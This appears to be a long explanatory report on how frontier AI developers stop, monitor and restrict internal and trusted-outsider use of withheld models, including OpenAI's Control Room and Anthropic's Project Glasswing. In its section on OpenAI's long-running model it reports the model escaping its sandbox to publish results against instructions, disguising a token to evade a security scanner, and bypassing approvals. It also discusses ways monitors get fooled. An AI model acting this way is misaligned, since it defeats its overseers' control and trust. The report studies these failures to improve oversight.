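Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. Reviewers who see many harmless alerts may dismiss the next one too readily, particularly if stopping the work would delay a colleague.

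In November OpenAI introduced a central system for carrying out the decision to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a service connected to every research job that asks a model for output. Raj sets out how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's software obtains a unique number from Control Room.
2. The job sends this number each time it asks a model for output.
3. The servers that run the model check with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
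4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room its number, and the servers refuse all further requests from it.

Stopping a job does not require the job's own software to respond to the order. This matters because researchers constantly write and change that software, and one faulty job could fail to respond. The servers that run the models use fewer programs and are more uniform, so OpenAI can protect them more reliably.

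Output stops within 35 seconds of the order. The servers keep a temporary record of which jobs have permission so they don't have to check with Control Room for every request, and a job that has been ordered to stop can keep running until that record expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

Control Room is "fail-closed", meaning that if it breaks down or an attacker disables it, the servers refuse all requests until it returns. Disabling it therefore halts research instead of letting models run without it. But an ordinary technical fault also halts research, which gives staff a reason to want a way around the system. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian-language news report, OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system. When Control Room was announced, the fail-closed rule already covered research on frontier models,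 and OpenAI was extending it to other research.

Stopping a model's output does not undo what the model has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program the model had started on another company's computer could also keep running. Staff therefore need a way to shut down the machines and warn anyone the model has reached.

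### How long a stop takes

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system identifying a concern. With the 30 minutes for staff to judge it and the 35 seconds for Control Room to act, the maximum total time is 60 minutes and 35 seconds.

| Step | People decide | The monitor orders the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring identifies a concern | Not counted | Not counted |
| Alert | Up to 30 minutes | No need to wait for it |
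| Judgement by staff | Up to 30 minutes | No need to wait for it |
| Control Room stops the output | Up to 35 seconds | Up to 35 seconds |
| Total | Up to 60 minutes 35 seconds | Up to 35 seconds, plus any further automated checks |

An agent that takes one action every five seconds could take 727 actions in the full hour and 35 seconds, but only seven in the final 35 seconds. Control Room makes the last step quick and dependable, but most of the possible delay comes before it.

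Automatic stops remove much of that delay in some cases. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the monitor can raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. By 18 November, OpenAI's system was also pausing work automatically whenever a research model reached the internet. For a clear breach like that, the published design cuts the wait after the monitor's decision from about an hour to about half a minute. For ambiguous behaviour, which staff have to judge, the two half-hours from August still appear to apply.

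OpenAI also expected the September run to stop automatically, which is a reason for caution. It took two and a half hours, about two and a half times as long as the slowest response the published figures allow. Control Room deals with one likely weakness, a job that does not obey an order to stop, but a monitor still has to recognise the problem and send that order.

The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to detect a problem. In Anthropic's incidents, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so stopping it within an hour of the first bad action would have prevented much of the activity. But Anthropic discovered the runs months later, so faster detection would have helped far more than a faster off switch.

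OpenAI could shorten the human stage by letting monitors stop more jobs without human approval, but they would also stop more jobs by mistake. If a monitor wrongly stopped 1% of 1,000 jobs a day, researchers would lose ten jobs and might press for a less sensitive monitor. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room, how many false alarms have stopped work, or any independent test of its speed.

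The 35-second figure and the account of the September delay come only from OpenAI. The two 30-minute limits are the company's own targets, and it has not published how often staff meet them. Outsiders may soon know more, as ITPro reports that METR will assess monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, will see records of flagged behaviour and interventions.

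### What isolation and monitoring cost

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitored. Monitoring increased the company's total computing use by a smaller percentage, because OpenAI also uses chips for work outside this monitoring. The computing power needed for monitoring varies considerably between jobs, and the August estimate may no longer be typical because OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all internal uses involving tools.

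Reinforcement learning on models intended for release stopped for two weeks in August, and the September pause lasted another 11 days. The two pauses total 25 days, though they covered different work and some jobs stayed on hold for longer. Other research and product work continued during the first pause, which Forlini describes as the first time OpenAI had halted any part of AI development over safety. The company had already suspended staff access to one model after limited internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed, as it explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

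OpenAI says the new security standards came at "great cost", but did not give a figure in its August announcement. Outside experts told Fortune that investigating the July break-in had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. That estimate does not include staff time, the rebuilt research environments or any sales lost because of a later release.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review at the end of August. It later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic says this delay was unrelated to any security incident. In the same report, OpenAI complains that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage,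 and that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

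## Governing use inside the developer

The developer has to decide which of its own people and automated agents may use a held-back model, and for what, even when sandboxes and stop orders limit what the model can do while running. These people and agents may be the model's only users, and they often work on the code and machines that will produce the next model.

### Why internal use differs from public use

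Internal models may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. Stix and colleagues argue that companies also have weaker incentives to make an internal system safe and reliable. A faulty product damages a company's reputation, whereas outsiders may never hear about a fault in an internal tool. Public systems are also likely to be tested more times and by a wider range of people.

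Once a model is public, outsiders can test it and complain, and companies often respond when a problem becomes visible. Kwon and Casper point out that when a company uses a model only internally, outsiders learn just what the company chooses to disclose. That leaves the company's own staff to find the faults.

Internal use is also riskier because of the work the model does. Bad code from a chatbot leaves a customer with one bad program, but a misaligned model working on its developer's training systems could pass a fault on to later models by hiding a weakness in the code or corrupting the data its successor learns from. Such work could also speed up the company's research without outsiders knowing.

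Giving staff broad access to a powerful model is attractive because a team without it gets much less done. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Anthropic reported an average fourfold gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview.

### Who gets access, and for which tasks

Restricting access to the model leaves fewer people who could misuse it, but also fewer who could notice misuse. If only the company's leaders have access, under strict secrecy agreements, almost nobody can object to what they do with it. This matters most if the leaders want to use the model to gain power. Giving access to selected teams is a reasonable compromise, as long as some team members are assigned to look for problems.

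The rules also have to depend on the task. Stix and colleagues distinguish light personal use, support for part of a project, and work as a virtual employee who makes decisions alone. An employee who asks the model a question sees the answer before anything happens, whereas a model working as a virtual employee may take thousands of actions before anyone checks them. A developer can ban some uses, such as letting a model change its own weights, handle customer data unsupervised or put code into live service by itself.

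An automated agent needs its own identity. If it works through an engineer's account, it gains all the engineer's permissions, and the logs may not show whether the agent or the engineer acted. Google DeepMind researchers suggested in 2025 that developers treat an AI system as a separate user with its own access controls. A developer could then withdraw the agent's access without locking out the engineer.

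The following example applies these ideas to a held-back model that is good at finding software flaws. It does not describe any company's policy.

| User | Permitted task | Permissions | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Test for dangerous abilities | A version without refusals, inside an isolated test area | Safety and security leads approve each project, for 30 days |
| Software engineers | Find and repair flaws in company code | The model may read code and suggest changes | A colleague reviews each change |
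| Automated coding agent | Complete a task that an engineer has set | Its own account, with a test copy of the code | A named engineer answers for its work |
| Training team | Improve the next model's training code | The model may suggest changes but not apply them | Two experts review each change |
| Executives | The same tasks as other staff | No special permissions | The same request process as other staff |
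| Sales staff | None | The public model only | Not applicable |

The row for executives is the hardest to enforce, because the people who approve requests usually report to them.

### Keeping records

A developer can enforce such a policy only if it knows how people and agents use the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed what companies had made public and argued in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2026) that much internal use was probably unmonitored. He compared an AI company to a biology laboratory that tests new pathogens. A car maker can test a prototype on its own grounds without endangering pedestrians elsewhere, but a pathogen can escape the laboratory, and a model that helps write a company's security code might escape too.

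At a minimum, Adler wants companies to log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer does not share), and follow up on anything worrying. He expects more capable models will also need controls that can intervene while the models are running.

OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 that it had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months, so the monitoring began before Adler's article appeared in January. His suspicion was already out of date for part of OpenAI's work, but he could not have known that, which supports his complaint about how little outsiders can see.

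SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions. None triggered the highest level of alert in real use, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the model. Even if there were only 20 million sessions, that is about one moderate alert per 20,000. OpenAI said the monitor had caught every interaction that employees separately reported, and others they had not. This is good evidence that the monitor catches what employees notice, but it doesn't show how much misbehaviour both missed.

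### How staff can report and object

An employee may want to report that a model has misbehaved, or to object to what the company is doing with it. Reporting misbehavior by a model is much easier because the employee need not accuse anyone. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, lists employee reports among the ways the company detects safety incidents. OpenAI also has a Raising Concerns Policy that explains how staff can bring up problems.

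Staff who object to an executive's decision need more protection. Stix and colleagues recommend a secure, anonymous reporting service run by an independent third party, which would pass reports to an oversight board and, where necessary, to government agencies. Companies would face penalties if they retaliated against staff by demoting, reassigning or harassing them. Stix and colleagues would also protect outside evaluators, and warn against relying on whistleblowers alone.

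A whistleblower's anonymity is also hard to preserve when few people have access. If eight employees can use a model and one reports how executives are using it, the executives have only eight people to suspect. The company's access logs may narrow the list further. Tight access restrictions therefore increase the need for an independent body that can inspect the records without waiting for a complaint.

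Some people, including Mills's unnamed sources, have taken their concerns about Anthropic and OpenAI to the press. This suggests that a policy for raising concerns is not enough to make people willing to raise them under their own names. It doesn't prove that the companies' own channels had failed, because outsiders don't know whether those people had tried them.

### Five recommendations and what companies do now

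*AI Behind Closed Doors*, published by Stix and colleagues in April 2025, found no real governance of internal deployment. It made five recommendations to AI companies, and practice has since moved towards some of them.

One proposal is that companies test for scheming before staff use a model, and check that safeguards would hold if a scheming model passed the test. OpenAI's alignment test and safety review before internal use are steps toward this, as is Google DeepMind's promise to review safety cases for some internal models. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal use. These measures are progress, but a 24-hour test can't include a run longer than a day, and some models now work for days or weeks.

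The next recommendation is a written internal usage policy, with access that narrows as models become more capable. Selected, security-cleared staff, such as security researchers, would get full access, while sales teams might get none. Everyone would complete training before using a model and, like customers, accept terms of use. Companies could add technical limits, such as permissions that expire and a cap on how much critical code a model may write by itself.

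OpenAI's framework limits use of unreleased models to authorised staff, whose access it reviews regularly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was tightening permissions across its research systems in August. Anthropic has reduced standing access to its weights and customer data. In a research proposal, Google DeepMind researchers supported restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users and uses, but they were not describing company practice. None of these statements includes a cap on critical code, which would directly restrict the most valuable work.

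Stix and colleagues propose two bodies to enforce the rules. An Internal Deployment Team of employees would test the model, apply the access limits and report its findings. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would decide whether staff may use the model at all, write the usage policy and audit permissions. They prefer a board of outside experts, or of government officials once a model becomes a national security concern.

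OpenAI divides the work in a similar way, but its own leaders make the final decision. Stix and colleagues concede that an outside board is only as strong as its authority, and they cite OpenAI as an example. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of that board left.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outsiders examine the risk from their internal agents. These assessors could give an independent opinion, but an overseeing board would also have the power to refuse a proposed use.

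Stix and colleagues recommend that, before deploying a model internally, developers share its test results and usage rules with selected government agencies and the staff who will use it. The public would get only an outline, partly to avoid encouraging competitors to race. OpenAI promises public disclosure only for major deployments, whereas Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview without offering the model to the public. Some laws now require reports on internal use, although Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers such use.

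The last recommendation is to draw up disaster plans with governments. A government agency would hold the plans, which would set out who must act and how to contain the damage. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for investigating and containing incidents and for reporting them where the law requires. That would help in an emergency, but it is a company plan in which the government's main role is to receive reports.

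### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's clearest account of how its internal rules work in practice, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when staff began to use a general-purpose model that can work by itself for very long periods. In about May, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart.

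The company allowed limited internal use of the model under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways out of its sandbox.

In one test, OpenAI asked a model to improve on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significantly better training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit to GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then using it to publish the method.

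OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did no obvious harm, since the method was meant for a public contest. But OpenAI's model could have published a valuable trade secret by the same route, and OpenAI could not have taken it back.

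In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised both halves and rejoined them when its program ran, so that the scanner would not detect it. It told the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

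OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. Its controls mostly judged one action at a time, and splitting up a piece of text can look harmless until someone sees what the pieces are for. The company paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because its models had been getting worse at this as they worked.
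- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task, and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

These safeguards did better when OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, but that is debatable. One missed action was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no damage because, by luck, it timed out.

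OpenAI then restored limited access. It reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks, and it has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often. It did not disclose how many staff had access or how long the pause lasted.

The case supports starting with few users and close monitoring, since the model would have passed on the tests alone. It is weaker evidence that the repaired safeguards are good enough, because OpenAI is the only source and several quiet weeks are a short trial for a model that had failed in new ways. The day after the account appeared, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so lessons learned in one part of the company had not protected another.

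### How internal rules fail

Urgent work is a common reason to make an exception. An engineer repairing a failing system may ask for wider permissions, and the developer may forget to withdraw them afterwards. Agents can also take advantage of exceptions. In one of OpenAI's replays, the long-running model started a second coding session with a setting that skips approval requests and the sandbox, although it could have done the job without that setting.

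Permissions that expire are a sensible remedy. If an engineer gets emergency access for four hours, it ends on time even if everyone forgets about it. A log lets someone check later whether the emergency was real. These are established methods in computer security, and Anthropic's cut in standing access follows the same principle. But there is little public evidence about how often AI companies make exceptions or whether expiry dates reduce the harm.

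Rules also fail where activity is not monitored. OpenAI missed the Hugging Face break-in partly because it had concentrated its monitoring on other work. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. He found broad permissions, some cloud jobs that were not monitored, and monitors that were easy to fool, though he thought the models of the time were too inept to do meaningful damage.

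Adler's remedy of logging everything addresses this directly. OpenAI's experience gives it some support, since the company detected the September breach after extending its monitoring, but one case is not much evidence.

A company also needs someone to look for work that is missing from the logs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a permanent team to check controls on models, systems and company governance. Such a team could, for example, compare the list of monitored jobs with the company's computing bills and investigate any difference. The idea is plausible and has precedents in other industries, but AI companies have yet to show how well it works for them.

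The hardest failure to correct occurs when the people who approve a model's work depend on the model to understand it. Suppose agents propose 2,000 code changes a day and a careful review of each takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. A company is more likely to let reviewers read the model's own summaries, or to have another AI system do the review, than to assign that many people.

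Random human checks would recover some of the protection. If experts review 10% of changes, a single harmful change has a 90% chance of escaping review. If sabotage requires 20 separate changes, the experts have an 88% chance of reviewing at least one of them. If they recognise only half of the harmful changes they review, their chance of catching the sabotage falls to 64%. Random checks work better against sabotage spread over many changes than against one well-placed flaw, so a developer should review every change to its most sensitive code.

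*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends that companies report what share of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and by what method. That would let outsiders see when human review was becoming a formality. But the paper also notes that pressure to publish what it finds can discourage a company from examining its own practices closely.

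The evidence for independent review is stronger. Anthropic's transcript monitors, for example, missed its most serious incident because they relied on the model's reasoning. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can pause a task, but the user may decide it was a false alarm and let the model continue. That user wants the task finished and may know little about it beyond what the model reports, so somebody else should decide how to respond to serious alerts.

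Even an independent reviewer needs reliable evidence. The OpenAI framework describes a top level of loss-of-control risk at which a model is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading human control. A clean monitoring report on such a model would be little reason to approve more access, so the developer would have to rely on withholding permissions instead.

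## Giving access to selected outsiders

When only a developer's own staff can use a held-back model, most of its benefits stay inside the company. A model that finds software flaws can't help a hospital or a power grid unless someone outside the company receives its findings. To spread the benefits, the developer has to trust outsiders whose computers, employees and motives it does not control.

### Sharing a model without handing it over

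Shevlane's main example in arguing for structured access was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that outsiders could query through a programming interface but not download. OpenAI banned some uses, including targeted political advertising. Researchers still learned a good deal about the model without a copy, such as how truthful its answers were.

His reasoning draws on the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time people can see what a technology does, they can no longer reverse it. A developer that keeps the weights can still withdraw access when harm appears. The reasoning is weaker for a model that finds software flaws. If a criminal has already used it to find a way into a hospital's network, closing the criminal's account does not fix the flaw. The developer therefore has to choose users more carefully at the start, which is the purpose of trusted access.

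Approval changes what the model will do for a user. OpenAI published a comparison of responses to a request involving a known flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or declined to write an attack and offered safer help, such as a program that looks for vulnerable versions. For an approved user, the same model built a deliberately vulnerable test server and the code to attack it. Defenders use such code to check that a repair works, but an attacker could use it against a real server.

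### Running a trusted-access programme

The developer first chooses which purposes to allow. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers in the rules of its *Cyber Verification Program*, which are unusually detailed (as of early December 2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised test attacks, writing tools that exploit flaws | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank payments |
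| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were running late | None |
| Reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |

No tier permits extortion, election interference, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. Other cases are harder to judge from the request alone, because an authorised test attack and a crime can involve the same commands. The difference is whether the system's owner has given permission. The model usually cannot verify that, so the developer has to check the applicant instead.

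Anthropic requires an individual to show government photo identification and may also ask for a live selfie. A company's internal testing team has to show that its employer runs a real security programme, that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and that its members have relevant qualifications or published work. A small testing firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent client reference, among other evidence. Anthropic prefers proof it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

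Applicants must also protect their own accounts. For the upper two tiers, they need login methods that resist phishing, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks on staff. But applicants attest to these controls themselves in the application, so Anthropic depends partly on their honesty.

Some applicants may be rejected for reasons they cannot change. Anthropic said in October that it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert its access or force it to hand that access over. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

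Approved customers may use the model on their own systems, but need separate permission to serve clients with it. A security firm can apply to have its staff run the model and deliver a finished report, but it cannot yet get permission to sell a product that lets clients write their own instructions to the model. In the upper tiers, if an organisation exceeds its user limit, everyone in it loses access until it is back within the limit.

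Anthropic also stores what users of Mythos models ask and receive, for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Automated systems flag suspicious activity and people review the flags. Most customers of Amazon Bedrock cannot join because that cloud service doesn't yet support human review. Some eligible customers may continue with no data retention. Anthropic plans to let others store the records in their own cloud infrastructure, where its automated monitoring would still examine them. These exemptions protect confidential material, but they also leave investigators less evidence about some customers if a problem is discovered weeks later.

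Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. This lets it act quickly against misuse, but it leaves a hospital or grid operator that builds its defences around the model with little protection against a mistaken decision.

### Project Glasswing

These rules grew out of a much smaller programme. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public and launched Project Glasswing, which gave roughly 50 organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable one. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* names eleven of them: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks.

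Anthropic extended the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many vendors whose software other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

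Anthropic was in a hurry because it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. The first may have been Astra, which OpenAI released about five months after Glasswing began. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, on which Mythos Preview had been the strongest model in May. Defenders therefore had only a short head start over other developers.

Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview in June, and vetted partners continued to use it, apart from an interruption under a US export-control order. In August, Anthropic began sharing the model's results with organisations that could not use it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct use is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can steer the model, whereas someone who receives only a suggested repair has much less influence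 over it. Customers of Claude Security, a product for businesses, could therefore have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with proposed fixes, each of which a person had to approve.

This is a looser version of the confinement theorists' idea of restricting an oracle's answers. Its weakness is that a list of unknown flaws is useful to an attacker even without instructions for exploiting them. The product is for code the customer owns, but anyone can download a copy of an open-source program, so the product's safety depends on how well Anthropic checks ownership.

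The three tiers followed in October, and Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access with no new review for current models. By late November, vetted security teams could apply to use Mythos 5.2 directly. Anthropic had also relaxed the safeguards on its public Fable models in September, letting users of Fable 5.1 search for software flaws but not develop ways to exploit them.

Approval for security work does not lift the biology safeguards, so Anthropic worked with the US government to develop a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, described the programme as invite-only in September, but by late November life scientists could apply. They may not need access for most work, since Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of general scientific tasks and its public version scored 74.6%. Access matters more for the narrower work that the public safeguards block.

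### OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Fairwind

Daybreak is OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber defence. Under OpenAI's terms at the end of November, individuals and organisations can apply for its Blue tier, which covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking repairs. The Red tier, for advanced test attacks and research into flaws, normally accepts only organisations. Red customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the company's specialised hacking model, and can use it through the programming interface only from approved network addresses.

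Even after approval, reduced refusals are off until users turn them on. This is sensible, since an employee who forgets about the setting gets the safer version. OpenAI also reserves reduced refusals on its newest models for the higher tier. Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them. OpenAI bans customers from reselling access or building it into products for others. It also says buying its services does not guarantee approval.

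Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for a much shorter time at the start. It announced the model on 30 September for members of its Fairwind programme. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes these members as governments and trusted partners that need Google's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets the organisations, limits access to approved teams and bans them from sharing it.

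Two weeks later, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, but not to free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Google had planned from the start to offer it to paying customers, so this was closer to a staged launch than to holding a model back. Two weeks is also very little time for defenders to find serious flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes.

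### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing has the most detailed public results. Within weeks, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, of which 400 were serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The partners made these findings themselves, and Anthropic reported them.

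Outsiders can't easily check the total. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, studies public records of flaws from 21 notable organisations, but those records omit flaws that a company has found but not disclosed.

Anthropic publishes more about its own scanning of open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw that would have let an attacker create a convincing fake website for a bank. The flaw was in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, and the maintainers have since fixed it.

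The totals for open-source software are less impressive at the repair stage. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, recorded the figures from Anthropic's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic updated them in November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
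| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled, but the backlog nearly tripled, growing by about 18 flaws a day. The true backlog may be smaller because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. Anthropic had also recorded 37,966 possible flaws by November, including those already reported. That total includes findings from other Claude models and many that nobody has checked, so it is a poor measure of how many real flaws remain.

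Six outside security firms check some of the findings for Anthropic. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% as real. The 94% includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it overstates how many reports were useful.

Claude also tends to overrate severity. Of the flaws Claude rated high or critical in the company's May sample, the reviewers judged only 62% to be high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but his comparison fits Anthropic's own figures.

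Garrity also noticed that the dashboard showed 421 fixes at the time, while a more detailed list showed 202. In November, Anthropic lowered some totals after finding that many reports duplicated its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard*. The correction somewhat supports Garrity's suspicion that nobody had reviewed the records closely enough. But his calculation that less than 1% of all findings had been fixed is too harsh, because it counts every unchecked finding as a real flaw that needs fixing.

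Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the company's refusal to release details "a big problem". Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. As a partial remedy, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the full description. Once the description is published, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding. The hash doesn't show whether the flaw was real or serious.

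Daniel Stenberg, the independent maintainer who leads curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, was unimpressed by the model itself. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report he received that identified one confirmed security flaw and about twenty well-explained ordinary bugs, with very few false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos "was primarily marketing", because earlier AI tools had led to more fixes in curl, though he acknowledged that those tools had the easier bugs to find.

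By contrast, Epoch AI examined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploiting flaws. The two conclusions are compatible, since Stenberg assessed how well the model finds flaws and Epoch how well it turns them into attacks. If both are right, most defenders needed a different ability from the one that best justified keeping Mythos from the public. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code.

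There is less evidence about OpenAI's programme. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google fixed a serious flaw in Chrome that GPT-5.6 Cyber had found, which gives outside confirmation of one result. OpenAI itself claims that the model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a well-known operating system.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

Business customers fix flaws faster than open-source projects partly because they can assign paid engineers to their own code. An open-source maintainer may be a volunteer who has to understand the report, write a fix, and make sure the fix doesn't break software that thousands of other people depend on. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

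Glasswing is only one source of work for maintainers. In *AI Security Tools Are Drowning Open Source Maintainers*, Kew quotes Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate. Many reports from other AI tools are of poor quality, and maintainers have to read them before dismissing them.

Anthropic adds to this work when it skips outside review. By November, it had sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reports, or 63%, without an independent check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and waiting for a reviewer leaves a real flaw open for longer. Delay also burdens maintainers. Garrity found 18 flaws that they had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

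The usual deadline for publishing security flaws makes the choice harder. Researchers conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner, and Anthropic does the same. The deadline pushes careless companies to act, but when an overloaded volunteer maintains the software, attackers may learn about a flaw before it is repaired.

Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups and in August announced a further $35 million in credits for using Claude. The credits can pay for AI-written repairs and automated testing, but they can't directly pay maintainers to review the repairs, although Anthropic itself identified human review as the bottleneck.

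### Borrowed access and copied answers

Vetting can also fail if an approved organisation's access reaches someone else. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group from a private channel on the chat service Discord used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on its first day. The Next Web adds that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. Bloomberg reported the intrusion two weeks after the launch, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

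The group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to a source cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). That was fortunate, but it may also have made the intrusion harder to notice, because a monitor that looks for attempted attacks would not normally flag an intruder who asks for help with a website. The developer also has to check that each request comes from an approved person, device and network. OpenAI's list of approved addresses for GPT-6 Cyber would stop someone who had only a stolen password, but not an approved employee who let a friend use the company's computer.

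An approved customer could also try to copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The copy would probably be weaker, and the customer would need a capable model to start from. Distillation works well for security tasks because the customer can run each attack in a test system and keep only the answers that work.

Price would not be much of an obstacle. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a customer collected 500,000 answers, with 500 tokens in each question and 2,000 in each answer, the input would cost $2,000 and the output $40,000. The total of $42,000 is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

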